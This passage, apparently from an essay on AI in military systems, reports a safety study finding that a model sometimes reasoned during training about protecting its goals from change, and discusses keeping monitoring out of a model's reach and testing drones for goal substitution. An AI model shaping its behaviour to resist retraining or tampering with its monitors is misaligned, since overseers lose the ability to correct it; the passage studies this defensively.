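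The same month, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned during training, without prompting, about how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that had learned to protect the first lorry and reasoned this way might behave during retraining in ways that kept the mistake.

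This evidence has little direct bearing on most weapons now in service. A vehicle classifier or a radar jammer cannot reason about its own training, and engineers need not give it access to the software that monitors it. The cases also come from companies that run enormous numbers of tasks, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how often.

They are much more relevant to a headquarters that uses a general-purpose model for planning, especially if the model can also run commands on the network. The ministry could keep the monitoring on a separate system that the model cannot alter. For narrower machines, testers should concentrate on situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different behaviour. With the escort drone, they could start by moving the commander to the third lorry.
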